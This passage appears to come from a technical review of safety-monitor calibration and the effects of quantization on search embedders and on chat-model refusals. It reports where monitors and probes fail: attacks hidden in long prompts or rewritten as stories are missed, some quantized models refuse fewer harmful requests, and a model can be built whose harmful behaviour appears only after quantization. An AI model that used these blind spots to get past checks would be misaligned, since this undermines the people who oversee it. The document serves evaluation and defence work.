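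To see why that number matters, suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless traffic scores above it. That can happen only if all $m$ cases came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most $0.95^m$. To keep this risk at or below 5%, the developer needs

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4,$$

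or 59 cases. With fewer, even the strictest threshold the data can supply does not give 95% confidence of staying within the budget. A 10% budget needs 29 cases, a 1% budget 299, and a budget of one false alarm per thousand harmless requests 2,995.

With only just enough harmless cases to set a threshold, the threshold has to be very cautious. On average, a new harmless case outscores the highest of 69 others only once in 70 times, or 1.4%, which is why the first monitor's false-alarm rate was so far below the 5% limit. For the refusal monitor, Gao had 372 harmless cases, enough to set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score and still stay within 5% with the same confidence.

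The cases also have to be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will handle. Ten attempts by an agent at the same task count as one case, because an alarm on any of them interrupts the user. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole task is 40%. The threshold for the agent monitor in the table was set on 100 harmless cases with a 10% false-alarm budget, but false alarms reached 18.7% on new cases. A result that bad would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the old and new cases came from the same distribution. Another version of the agent monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it detected none of the 38 dangerous cases on the 5% budget.

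Detection can improve while the ranking score falls. Gao retrained the activation monitor for refusals to concentrate on the part of the ranking where false alarms are rare. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection on the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms than before. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the result shows only that this can happen. A developer who picks the student with the highest AUROC could therefore choose the worse filter for a tight budget.

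### When the prompts get longer

Changes in traffic can do far more damage than a badly placed threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares the probes with language models given written instructions to classify the same prompts. The combined error in the last column also covers several other kinds of prompt and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

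| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
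| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |

On short prompts, the attention probe is almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost. When the attack is in a long prompt full of code, the probe misses 88% of attacks, while Flash misses 6%. The validation data contained no long prompts, so a developer who relied on that data would have had no warning of this. Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, similarly misses slightly more attacks than Flash in short prompts and about nine times as many in long ones.

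The failure comes from averaging. A simple probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and takes the mean. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of an attack score 5 and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 0.2 in a prompt of 50 tokens, just above a threshold of zero, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 500,000. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but enough irrelevant text can still outweigh them. The rolling-window probe averages ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which is 5 in both prompts.

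Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe needed only short training prompts. When a probe takes a maximum, longer prompts create more chances for a false alarm, and one probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Neither fix solved the other shifts. When a language model rewrote short attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

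Kramár and colleagues get their lowest error by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Flash can correct the probe's mistakes only in the uncertain cases, so an attack that the probe confidently scores as low never reaches it.

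## Quantized search models: steady nDCG and changed results

A search model's nDCG@10 can stay almost level while the top result changes for a fifth or more of all queries. This can happen even though near-equal ranking scores should be more convincing for search than for a safety filter, since a search model usually has no operating threshold and returns whatever ranks highest.

The search models are embedders, which turn each document and query into a vector, or list of numbers. A document's score depends on how closely the direction of its vector matches that of the query's vector. Rounding the embedder's weights slightly changes the vectors, which changes the scores.

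### One network, two tasks

In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of several networks to 4 bits and counted how often the top answer differed from the full model's. The top answer is the predicted class for a classifier and the first result for a search model.

| Network | Top answer changed, classification | Top answer changed, search |
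|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |
| Same text model, same vectors for both tasks | 8.6% | 41.2% |

The image search is artificial because each query is a test photograph and the model retrieves the most similar of the others, so a changed result may only replace one photograph of a car with another. The third row uses real search collections, but it compares a fine-tuned classifier with the original embedder. The last row removes that difference by using the same vectors for both tasks, and search results still change about five times as often as classifications.

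A changed result need not be a worse one, so Zhou and colleagues also used relevance labels from four public text collections.

| Embedder at 4 bits | Relative loss of nDCG@10 | Queries that lost a relevant first result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| BGE-large | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| E5-large-v2 | 7.6% | 18.6% |

The last column covers only queries whose first result was relevant before quantization. Zhou and colleagues describe the 15.6% as harmed, which is too strong, because across their embedders about a third of the relevant documents that lost first place were replaced by another relevant document. At that rate, roughly 10% of these queries ended up with an irrelevant first result.

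At 4 bits, 14.6% of the changed first results went from relevant to irrelevant, and 11.5% went from irrelevant to relevant. Another 7.1% replaced one relevant document with another, and in the remaining 66.8% neither document had a label. Swaps between unlabelled documents don't affect nDCG@10, and gains on some queries offset losses on others in the mean. If a query's only relevant document falls from first to second place, its nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.63, but the mean stays the same if another query's only relevant document rises from second to first.

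It is easiest to see gains and losses cancel out in CLIP, a model that finds images from captions, because each caption in the test has exactly one right image. Quantizing the larger version of CLIP to 4 bits lowered the share of captions whose right image came first from 59.8% to 59.1%. The right image dropped out of first place for 6.5% of captions and moved into first place for 5.7%.

### When the first result cannot change

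Suppose rounding moves no score by more than $e$. The first document scores $a$ and some rival scores $b$. At worst, the first falls to $a-e$ and the rival rises to $b+e$, which leaves a lead of

$$(a-e)-(b+e)=(a-b)-2e.$$

If the original lead $a-b$ was at least $2e$, this is never negative, so the rival cannot overtake. The runner-up is the closest rival, so a lead of $2e$ over it protects the first document against every rival. With a smaller lead, the worst case puts the runner-up ahead, so no weaker condition would give a guarantee. Zhou and colleagues point out that the condition is old and that their contribution is to measure how often models meet it.

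Take three documents:

| Document | Full model | Worst case for A, errors up to 0.01 | One possible outcome, errors up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A leads by 0.03. Errors of up to 0.01 in each score can close a gap of at most 0.02, so A stays first. Errors of up to 0.03 can close a gap of 0.06, which is enough for C to move from third place to first. The order could also stay the same, for example if all three scores rose by 0.03.

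Zhou and colleagues divided each input's lead by $2e$. A ratio of 1 or more means the first answer is safe. The median ratio was 5.73 for classification and 0.081 for search. About 86% of classification inputs met this condition, but only 3.5% of search queries did. The condition is strict for search because $e$ is the largest change among thousands of documents, most of which are far from the top. In text search, the first result changed for 53% of queries with a ratio below 0.05, 1.9% of those between 0.2 and 0.5, and almost none above 0.5.

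The same explanation applies when developers compress the stored vectors instead of the model. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, found that compression changed the outcome of 48.6% of comparisons with a lead below a quarter of the typical error, but none of the 309 with a lead above five times that error. Rotating the vectors before rounding them improved the overall rank correlation between exact and approximate distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but it also raised the share of wrong comparisons between the nearest document and its competitors from 5.8% to 8.8%.

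### Why search leaves small gaps

Zhou and colleagues attribute the small leads to how search models are trained. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and every training step raises the right class's score and lowers all the others, so the right class ends up well ahead. An embedder learns from a query, a matching document and a sample of other documents. The top two documents for a new query may never have been compared in training, in which case nothing has separated their scores.

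The CLIP results fit this explanation. Rounding changed the first result for 10.9% of captions when the full model had put the right image first, and for 45.1% when it had put a wrong image first. Training had separated the right image from the rest, but had not taught the model how to rank the wrong images against each other. The overall change rate is also less alarming because many of the changes replace one wrong answer with another. In text search, the number of documents doesn't seem to be the cause. On a collection of financial questions, the change rate stayed at about 42% when the number of documents grew from 1,000 to 57,638.

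But two documents may also have similar scores because they are about equally good answers, in which case training should not widen the gap between their scores. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether training could widen such gaps, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Small gaps between scores also mean that some results will change even without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures this for models that make decisions rather than search. Switching the software that ran a 27-billion-weight model changed about 155 of some 31,000 decisions, compared with 520 for one 8-bit version. The rate of change from switching software is far below the rates for search at 4 bits, but it could be higher for a search model with very small gaps. Low-precision arithmetic can also give two documents the same score, and then the measured nDCG depends on how the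 software breaks ties. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) therefore recommends computing the final scores at higher precision.

### A check that needs no labels

A deployed system runs only the quantized model, so it can't compute the original lead or $e$. Zhou and colleagues therefore calibrate a threshold in advance.

They run both models on a set of unlabelled queries. For each query, they take the quantized model's first document and calculate how much rounding raised its score relative to each of the others. The largest of these amounts is $S$. In the last column of the three-document example, C gained 0.03 while A lost 0.03, so $S$ is 0.06. A document that has overtaken the original first result started behind it, so its new lead must be smaller than its relative gain, as C's lead of 0.01 is. Therefore, if the quantized model's lead is at least $S$, the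 first result has not changed.

The threshold comes from the calibration queries' values of $S$. With 99 queries and a risk level $\alpha$ of 10%, it is the 90th smallest value. A new query of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so its $S$ exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. The system accepts a result when the quantized lead reaches the threshold. A result that is both accepted and changed must have an $S$ above the threshold, so

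$$P(\text{accepted and changed})\le\alpha.$$

The guarantee limits changed results as a share of all inputs, not of accepted ones. In text search at the 10% level, the check accepted only 11.3% of queries, so 10 of those 11.3 percentage points, or 88% of the accepted results, could have changed without breaking the guarantee. At the 1% level, it accepted 4.8% of queries, and the guarantee would allow about a fifth of them to have changed. In the tests, however, none of the accepted search results had changed at either level. For one image classifier at the 10% level, the check accepted 85.2% of inputs, of which 1.5% had changed.

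The bound is an average, like an overall score, so if a subject makes up 1% of queries, every one of those queries could return a changed result without violating the bound. The bound also holds only for traffic similar to the calibration queries.

Heavier rounding removes most of the check's value. At 3 bits, the check accepted no search results. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found a similar limit in image classifiers. When the quantized model had lost accuracy, the lead no longer predicted which classifications would change.

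### Spending extra bits on the sensitive layers

A developer can send the few inputs to which a classifier gives close scores to the full model. Nearly all of a search model's inputs have close scores, so Zhou and colleagues instead change which layers get the most bits.

They quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits, rerun 128 unlabelled queries and record how much the score gap between the documents originally ranked first and second typically changes. They divide this change by the number of weights in the layer, because each extra bit of precision adds storage for every weight. The layers with the highest results get 4 bits and the rest get 3, for an average of 3.5 bits.

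| Setting, mean of six embedders on four collections | First result changed | First result relevant |
|---|---|---|
| All layers at 3 bits | 61.0% | 35.1% |
| 3.5 bits, allocated by error in the weights | 43.1% | 46.0% |
| 3.5 bits, allocated by movement of the gap | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| All layers at 4 bits | 23.3% | 50.5% |

Adding half a bit, well placed, gives almost three-quarters of the benefit of adding a whole one. This uses fewer bits, but it doesn't preserve the ranking, because a third of first results still change. Better rounding methods also help. At 4 bits, the best of the six methods that Zhou and colleagues tried cut the change rate of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 33.4% to 22.5%.

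Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) later tested a related method in *Quantize by Drift*, with less encouraging results. They gave more bits to the parts of an embedder whose rounding moved its output vectors furthest. On three models held out from development, this moved the vectors less than using 3 bits everywhere at the same size, but scored 0.85 to 1.01 nDCG points lower. The method did help in one case with a tighter size limit, where nDCG fell to 5.3 under uniform rounding, compared with 28.8 under theirs. Vector movement is a different signal from the gap, so this doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues, but a smaller change from the full model evidently doesn't guarantee better results.

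### Why another study found little damage

Han (2026), in *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, tested five embedders from four families and reached a milder conclusion. The rankings changed here too. At 4 bits, 13 to 22% of the top ten documents were new, and the original tenth document dropped out for about half the queries. But no model lost a full nDCG point on average, and 97.8% of the documents that dropped out were irrelevant. Each model's average Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that reach the top ten, changed by less than a point.

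The 97.8% figure overstates how well relevant documents were protected, because most of the top ten was irrelevant to begin with. Han's figures for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B allow an estimate of the actual protection. At 2 bits, virtually the whole top ten dropped out, and 10.6% of the lost documents were relevant, so relevant documents must have made up about 10.6% of the original lists. At 4 bits, they made up 2.1% of the losses, which works out to about 5% of the relevant documents dropping out, compared with 26% of the irrelevant ones. Relevant documents were much less likely to drop out, as expected from the argument about gaps.

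When Zhou and colleagues tested the same model, 23.3% of queries with a relevant document in the top ten lost at least one such document. Han's counts imply a very different result, with about 250 relevant documents lost over 5,015 queries, so at most about 5% of all queries lost one.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different uses of "4 bits". Han rounds weights in groups of 16 and stores a 16-bit step size and a 16-bit offset for each group, which adds 2 bits per weight, for a total of 6. Zhou and colleagues use groups of 128 without an offset, so each weight takes little more than 4 bits. When Han switched to groups of 128, this model's nDCG loss on two public collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, rose from 0.1% to 3.8%. That is about half of the 7.5% loss that Zhou and colleagues measured on those two collections and two others. The missing offset and the extra collections may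 account for the rest.

The collections matter too. Nearly nine-tenths of Han's queries come from SkillRet, a search task for AI agents' skills in which each query has only one to three relevant documents. Han's counts for another embedder, EmbeddingGemma, vary widely between collections:

| Collection | Queries | Documents that left the top ten | Relevant ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 300 | 347 | 0 |
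| SkillRet | 4,392 | 6,506 | 113 |
| NFCorpus (medical) | 323 | 390 | 59 |

On NFCorpus, up to 18% of queries lost a relevant document, which is within the range Zhou and colleagues report for their models. The pooled figure of 97.8% mostly reflects SkillRet.

The two studies also count different things. If a relevant document slips from first place to third, Zhou and colleagues record a lost first result, while Han records nothing because the document is still in the top ten. If a query loses one of its eight relevant documents, Zhou and colleagues count one affected query, while Han counts one lost document. Running both rounding schemes on the same collections and counting both ways would show how much disagreement remains.

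The label "8-bit" can mislead in the same way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, rounding only the weights to 8 bits changed 2.5% of first search results, while rounding the activations as well changed 52.6%. They used one fixed scale for each set of activations, and a finer scheme might change fewer results.

### When a changed result is a safety problem

Neither study measured a safety outcome, such as whether people who act on a document come to harm. Relevance labels record only whether the document answers the query.

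The changes matter for safety only if the system acts on the first few results, the documents that trade places lead to different actions, and no later step catches the difference. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for clinical references in which the doctor's computer can fetch just the highest-scoring passage. If rounding replaced current dosing advice with an outdated page, the doctor might not see the current advice. The change would be harmless if both pages gave the same dose, and a doctor who reads all ten results of an ordinary search is less exposed to such swaps. If a chatbot reads the results instead, changed documents can change its answers, as they did for 24 to 32% of factual questions in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests.

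A safety filter could also use search to find the stored example most similar to a new request and copy its label. If quantizing the search model changed which example was nearest, the filter's decision would change only if the two examples had different labels. The filter's developer could count those cases, and the count would be a better measure of safety than nDCG or the share of changed results.

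The documents that enter the list deserve as much attention as those that leave it. nDCG@10 scores an unlabelled page with dangerous instructions the same as a harmless unlabelled page. An evaluator who cares about harm therefore has to label at least the documents that newly enter the top ten for harm as well as relevance.

Neither study separated common subjects from rare ones. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), full-precision embedders already do poorly on questions about specific people, places and things, and handle mainly the common ones that appeared in their training data. If queries about a rare disease also have unusually small leads, rounding will change their results more often than average. A developer can test for that without relevance labels by comparing the leads and changed results for those queries with those for other queries.

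## Quantized chat models: steady quality and changed refusals

A quantized chat model can write as well as the full model and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. In other cases it refuses about as many as before, or more. Chat models write replies instead of ranking items, so developers usually compare text quality or accuracy, not AUROC. Text quality and accuracy are averaged over ordinary tasks that give the model nothing to refuse, so these scores can stay the same even if the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

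### Nine versions that kept their quality and lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six open language models with a baseline for each model. Including the baselines, this makes 51 pairs of model and format. The models have 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. The baseline was the 16-bit model for the four smaller ones and an 8-bit version for the two largest.

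Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and writing code. The main score was BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text, and other scores measured word overlap and coherence. Separate safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with one of two methods, AWQ or GPTQ. AWQ protects the weights that multiply the largest activations. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. All the other versions were GGUF files, the format that Ollama and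 llama.cpp use to run models on personal computers.

| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Versions tested | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q8_0 to Q4_K_M | 8 to 4.85 | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The bit widths come from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an earlier write-up of the same experiments. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also stopped refusing many requests, but their text quality collapsed too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

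Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, using 36 pairings of a quality measure and a safety measure. Every pairing had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is roughly what one would expect if quality carried no information about safety, since the six models' signs would then be mixed 97% of the time by chance. The result is good evidence against a reliable link between quality and safety, though each correlation covers only a handful of versions.

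### Lost refusals or new wording?

The drops of 12 to 68 points come from a keyword detector, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of about 15 phrases. According to Banterhearts, it misses contractions such as "I can't". If a model really refuses a share $\pi$ of requests, the detector reports

$$m=s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi),$$

where $s$ is the share of refusals it recognizes and $c$ is the share of other replies it correctly ignores. Suppose both the full and the quantized model refuse 90% of requests, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it recognizes 90% of the full model's refusals but only 60% of the quantized model's, it reports 81% and 54%. The 27-point drop comes entirely from a change in wording.

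Banterhearts also had a language model judge the replies. Here are four of the nine hidden dangers under both measures.

| Version | Change in BERTScore | Refusals found by keywords | Refusals found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100% → 96.4% |
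| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% |

The last two rows are the only hidden dangers among the GGUF files, and by the judge's count neither refusal rate fell by close to ten points. The two measures can differ widely. Quantizing Llama-3.2-1B to Q2_K lowered its refusal rate to 36.8% by keywords but only to 97.7% by the judge. Either the model was refusing in words the keywords missed, or the judge counted garbled text as refusals.

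The judge's results better support the drops in refusals under AWQ and GPTQ. Of the seven hidden dangers made with these methods, five are based on Llama and phi-2, and the judge found drops of 22 to 44 points in those. The other two are versions of Mistral-7B, for which keyword matching is unreliable. It detected refusals in only 23.6% of the baseline's replies, while the judge detected them in 91.3%.

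Sampling noise is a smaller worry. Each refusal rate is based on 220 prompts, and Banterhearts put the smallest reliably detectable change at 18.3 points, which is cautious for that many prompts. The smallest of the nine losses was for Mistral-7B under GPTQ, where keyword refusals fell from 52 to 25. That drop is over three standard errors even if we treat the two runs as independent.

Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies and answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the hidden dangers changed category. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the AWQ and GPTQ losses. The unchanged categories are harder to interpret, because the published refusal losses are based on keywords, so a second judge can't change them. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, reports a kappa of 0.013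 between automated classifiers and judges on one set of harmful requests, where 0 is chance agreement.

Keyword detectors can miscount refusals, and human labels help show by how much. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight chat models with under 2 billion weights. Their first detector missed one model family's refusals because those models wrote a curly apostrophe where the keyword list had a straight one. With a corrected detector, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits, with a drop of 18.5 points for SmolLM2-1.7B but only 0.4 points for Llama-3.2-1B. After calibrating against two human annotators, they estimated the average drop at 3.6 points and the rise in harmful compliance at 2.6 points.

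### Screening by how a model words its refusals

Kadadekar turned the change in wording into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the share with an opening that no other refusal uses
- the overall variety of openings
- the average length.

The score is a weighted sum of each feature's scaled shift from the baseline, with more weight on features that correlated more strongly with refusal losses. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, the share with a unique opening rose by 41 points, and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. The model scored 0.43, far above Kadadekar's low-risk cutoff of 0.10.

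With that cutoff, the screen flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and placed 23 of the 45 quantized versions in the low-risk group. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 versions on which the screen was tested. Refitting the weights with each version left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Even with all ten caught, the 95% range for the true detection rate starts at 72%.

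Because the keyword detector recognizes refusals by their wording, new wording can produce both a high score and an apparent loss of refusals. The share of unique openings also tends to rise when fewer refusals are left to compare. The screen also saves little work, because the developer still has to send the model harmful prompts and collect its replies, and a judge could then count the refusals directly.

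### The same bit width, a different result

Llama-3.2-1B kept far more of its refusals under Q3_K_S than under AWQ or GPTQ, even though Q3_K_S uses fewer bits. Bit width therefore can't explain why refusals collapsed under AWQ and GPTQ. Those two methods might damage refusals in particular, or something may have gone wrong in preparing or running these checkpoints.

Banterhearts made these quantized models with default settings and ran them in Transformers, while the baselines ran in Ollama. The prompts were the same, but both the compression and the software differed. Running the uncompressed models in Transformers would separate the two effects.

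The rise in text quality is another reason for caution, because four-bit rounding would not normally raise BERTScore by 8 points. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals. But Kadadekar measured quality on summaries, code and other ordinary tasks, where there should be few refusals to replace. A difference in software or output format could have raised the quality score, and might have affected refusals too.

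Other 4-bit versions of the same models behaved very differently. Llama-3.2-1B had the 0.4-point loss mentioned above when Abbas and colleagues rounded it with NF4, a method built into Transformers, but it lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ in Kadadekar's test. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made new AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the AWQ version complied about as often as the full model, and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. In Kadadekar's versions of that model, the refusal rate had fallen by 21 to 23 points. Kaya's results show that neither method always causes a collapse, but they do not refute Kadadekar's, because Kaya used other prompts, other software and smaller groups of weights.

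A quantization run can also fail. Kaya's GPTQ version of another model, Qwen2.5-3B, was so bad at predicting ordinary text that Kaya left it out. A quality check would have detected this failure. An attacker can also build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone quantizes it.

Kaya then tested whether refusals depend on the size of the rounding error or on its exact pattern. Rounding changes the weights $W$ by an error $E$, and Kaya built models with weights $W+aE$. Setting $a=1$ reproduces the real 4-bit version, while $a=-1$ gives its mirror image, in which every weight moves equally far in the opposite direction. In the earlier six-weight example, rounding lowered the output from 0.61 to 0.48, and the mirror image would raise it to 0.74. Kaya also built six models with random errors of the same size, three by shuffling the real errors and three by drawing new ones.

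| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in jailbreak prompts answered (points) |
|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | −10.3 |
| Half the 4-bit error | −5.8 |
| Mirror image | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, mean | −1.1 |
| Q4_K_M | +2.5 |
| 8-bit | −1.3 |

The full model answered 45.0% of the prompts. The change depends mainly on the specific error, because the effects of random errors of the same size nearly cancel out on average. But the shuffled errors alone averaged −4.8 points, so part of the shift may be a more general response to disturbance. The half-error model is the most relevant to parity because its refusals changed even though its ability to predict ordinary text barely did.

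The default 4-bit model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer. In a different test, however, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the full model. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the full model. In a sample labeled by humans, the increase was 19.4 points, with a range from 6 to 33.

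Even 8-bit rounding changed the judged outcome for 3 to 10% of prompts in Kaya's models, while the overall rates held steady. A few changed replies are therefore weak evidence that a quantized model has become less safe. It is more useful to compare the overall rates on the same prompts, and to include an 8-bit version to measure how many labels change even when the rates do not.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights unchanged and quantized the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that a model stores as it reads and writes text. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. No single bit width was safe for all eleven models.

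### Quantized models that kept their safety scores

Von Rad and colleagues found almost no link between how much performance a compressed model retained and how much safety it retained. Truthfulness, robustness to altered inputs and ethics did follow performance, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. One plausible reason for the difference is that a truthful answer requires knowledge, so a model that loses knowledge also becomes less truthful, while refusing requires little knowledge.

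The safety correlation of −0.04 is based on only 17 combinations of method and model, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The six quantized models are more informative about parity because each kept at least 97% of its scores on knowledge tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge kept | Llama-3.1-8B, safety kept | Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge kept | Qwen-2.5-7B, safety kept |
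|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9% | 84.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2% | 101.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% |

GPTQ preserved knowledge best in Llama but did worst on safety in both models. Its poor safety results fit Kadadekar's, but AWQ did much better here than in Kadadekar's test.

A compressed model can also lose performance without becoming less safe. Pruning half of Llama's weights with a method called Wanda left it with 40% of its reasoning score but 100.7% of its safety score. The same method left Qwen with 79% of its reasoning score and only 76.7% of its safety score.

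The safety score is itself an average of three parts: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can lose on the first two and gain on the third. For example, if it keeps 80% of its jailbreak resistance and 95% of its misuse refusals but rises to 125% on avoiding unnecessary refusals, its safety score is still 100%. A developer who wants to know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests has to look at the three parts separately.

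The largest of these studies by number of replies is fairly reassuring about ordinary 4-bit quantization. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), and collected about 322,000 responses, with six language models as judges. At 4 bits, attack success (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful reply) stayed level or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

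They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often. In vulnerable models, raising the temperature made the decision to refuse or comply much less stable, even when average attack success changed little. Their measure of this instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.

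An average can hide this kind of risk. Suppose one model always complies with the same fifth of harmful prompts, while another has a one-in-five chance of complying each time it receives any harmful prompt. Both have an attack success rate of 20%, but a user who sends the second model the same prompt five times has a 67% chance of at least one harmful reply, since $1-0.8^5\approx0.67$. Evaluators therefore need to sample several replies per prompt if users will run the model at a high temperature. In Prasad and Pal's tests, quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

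### Recognising danger without refusing it

One study does use a ranking metric, but it ranks prompts by what happens inside the model before it replies. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. A harmless prompt might be a question about how to kill a computer process.

For each prompt, they stop just before the model writes its first token. At every layer, a tool called the Jacobian lens translates the activations into the words the model is closest to using later. They count how many of the top 100 words are on a fixed list related to risk, illegality and refusal, then add up the counts over all layers. The AUROC of this total measures how well it separates the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones.

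At 8 bits, this AUROC changed by about 0.001 in five of the six models and by 0.011 in the sixth. The 4-bit results varied more. The last two columns show the share of dangerous prompts that received a harmful answer, according to an automated grader.

| Model | AUROC, full | AUROC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, full | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
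| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Qwen3-1.7B became worse at separating dangerous from harmless prompts but gave slightly fewer harmful answers. The share of harmful answers did not rise at 4 bits in any of the six models. This is one of the better examples of quantization preserving behaviour, though a test of 313 prompts can't rule out a real increase of about three percentage points in Qwen3-4B.

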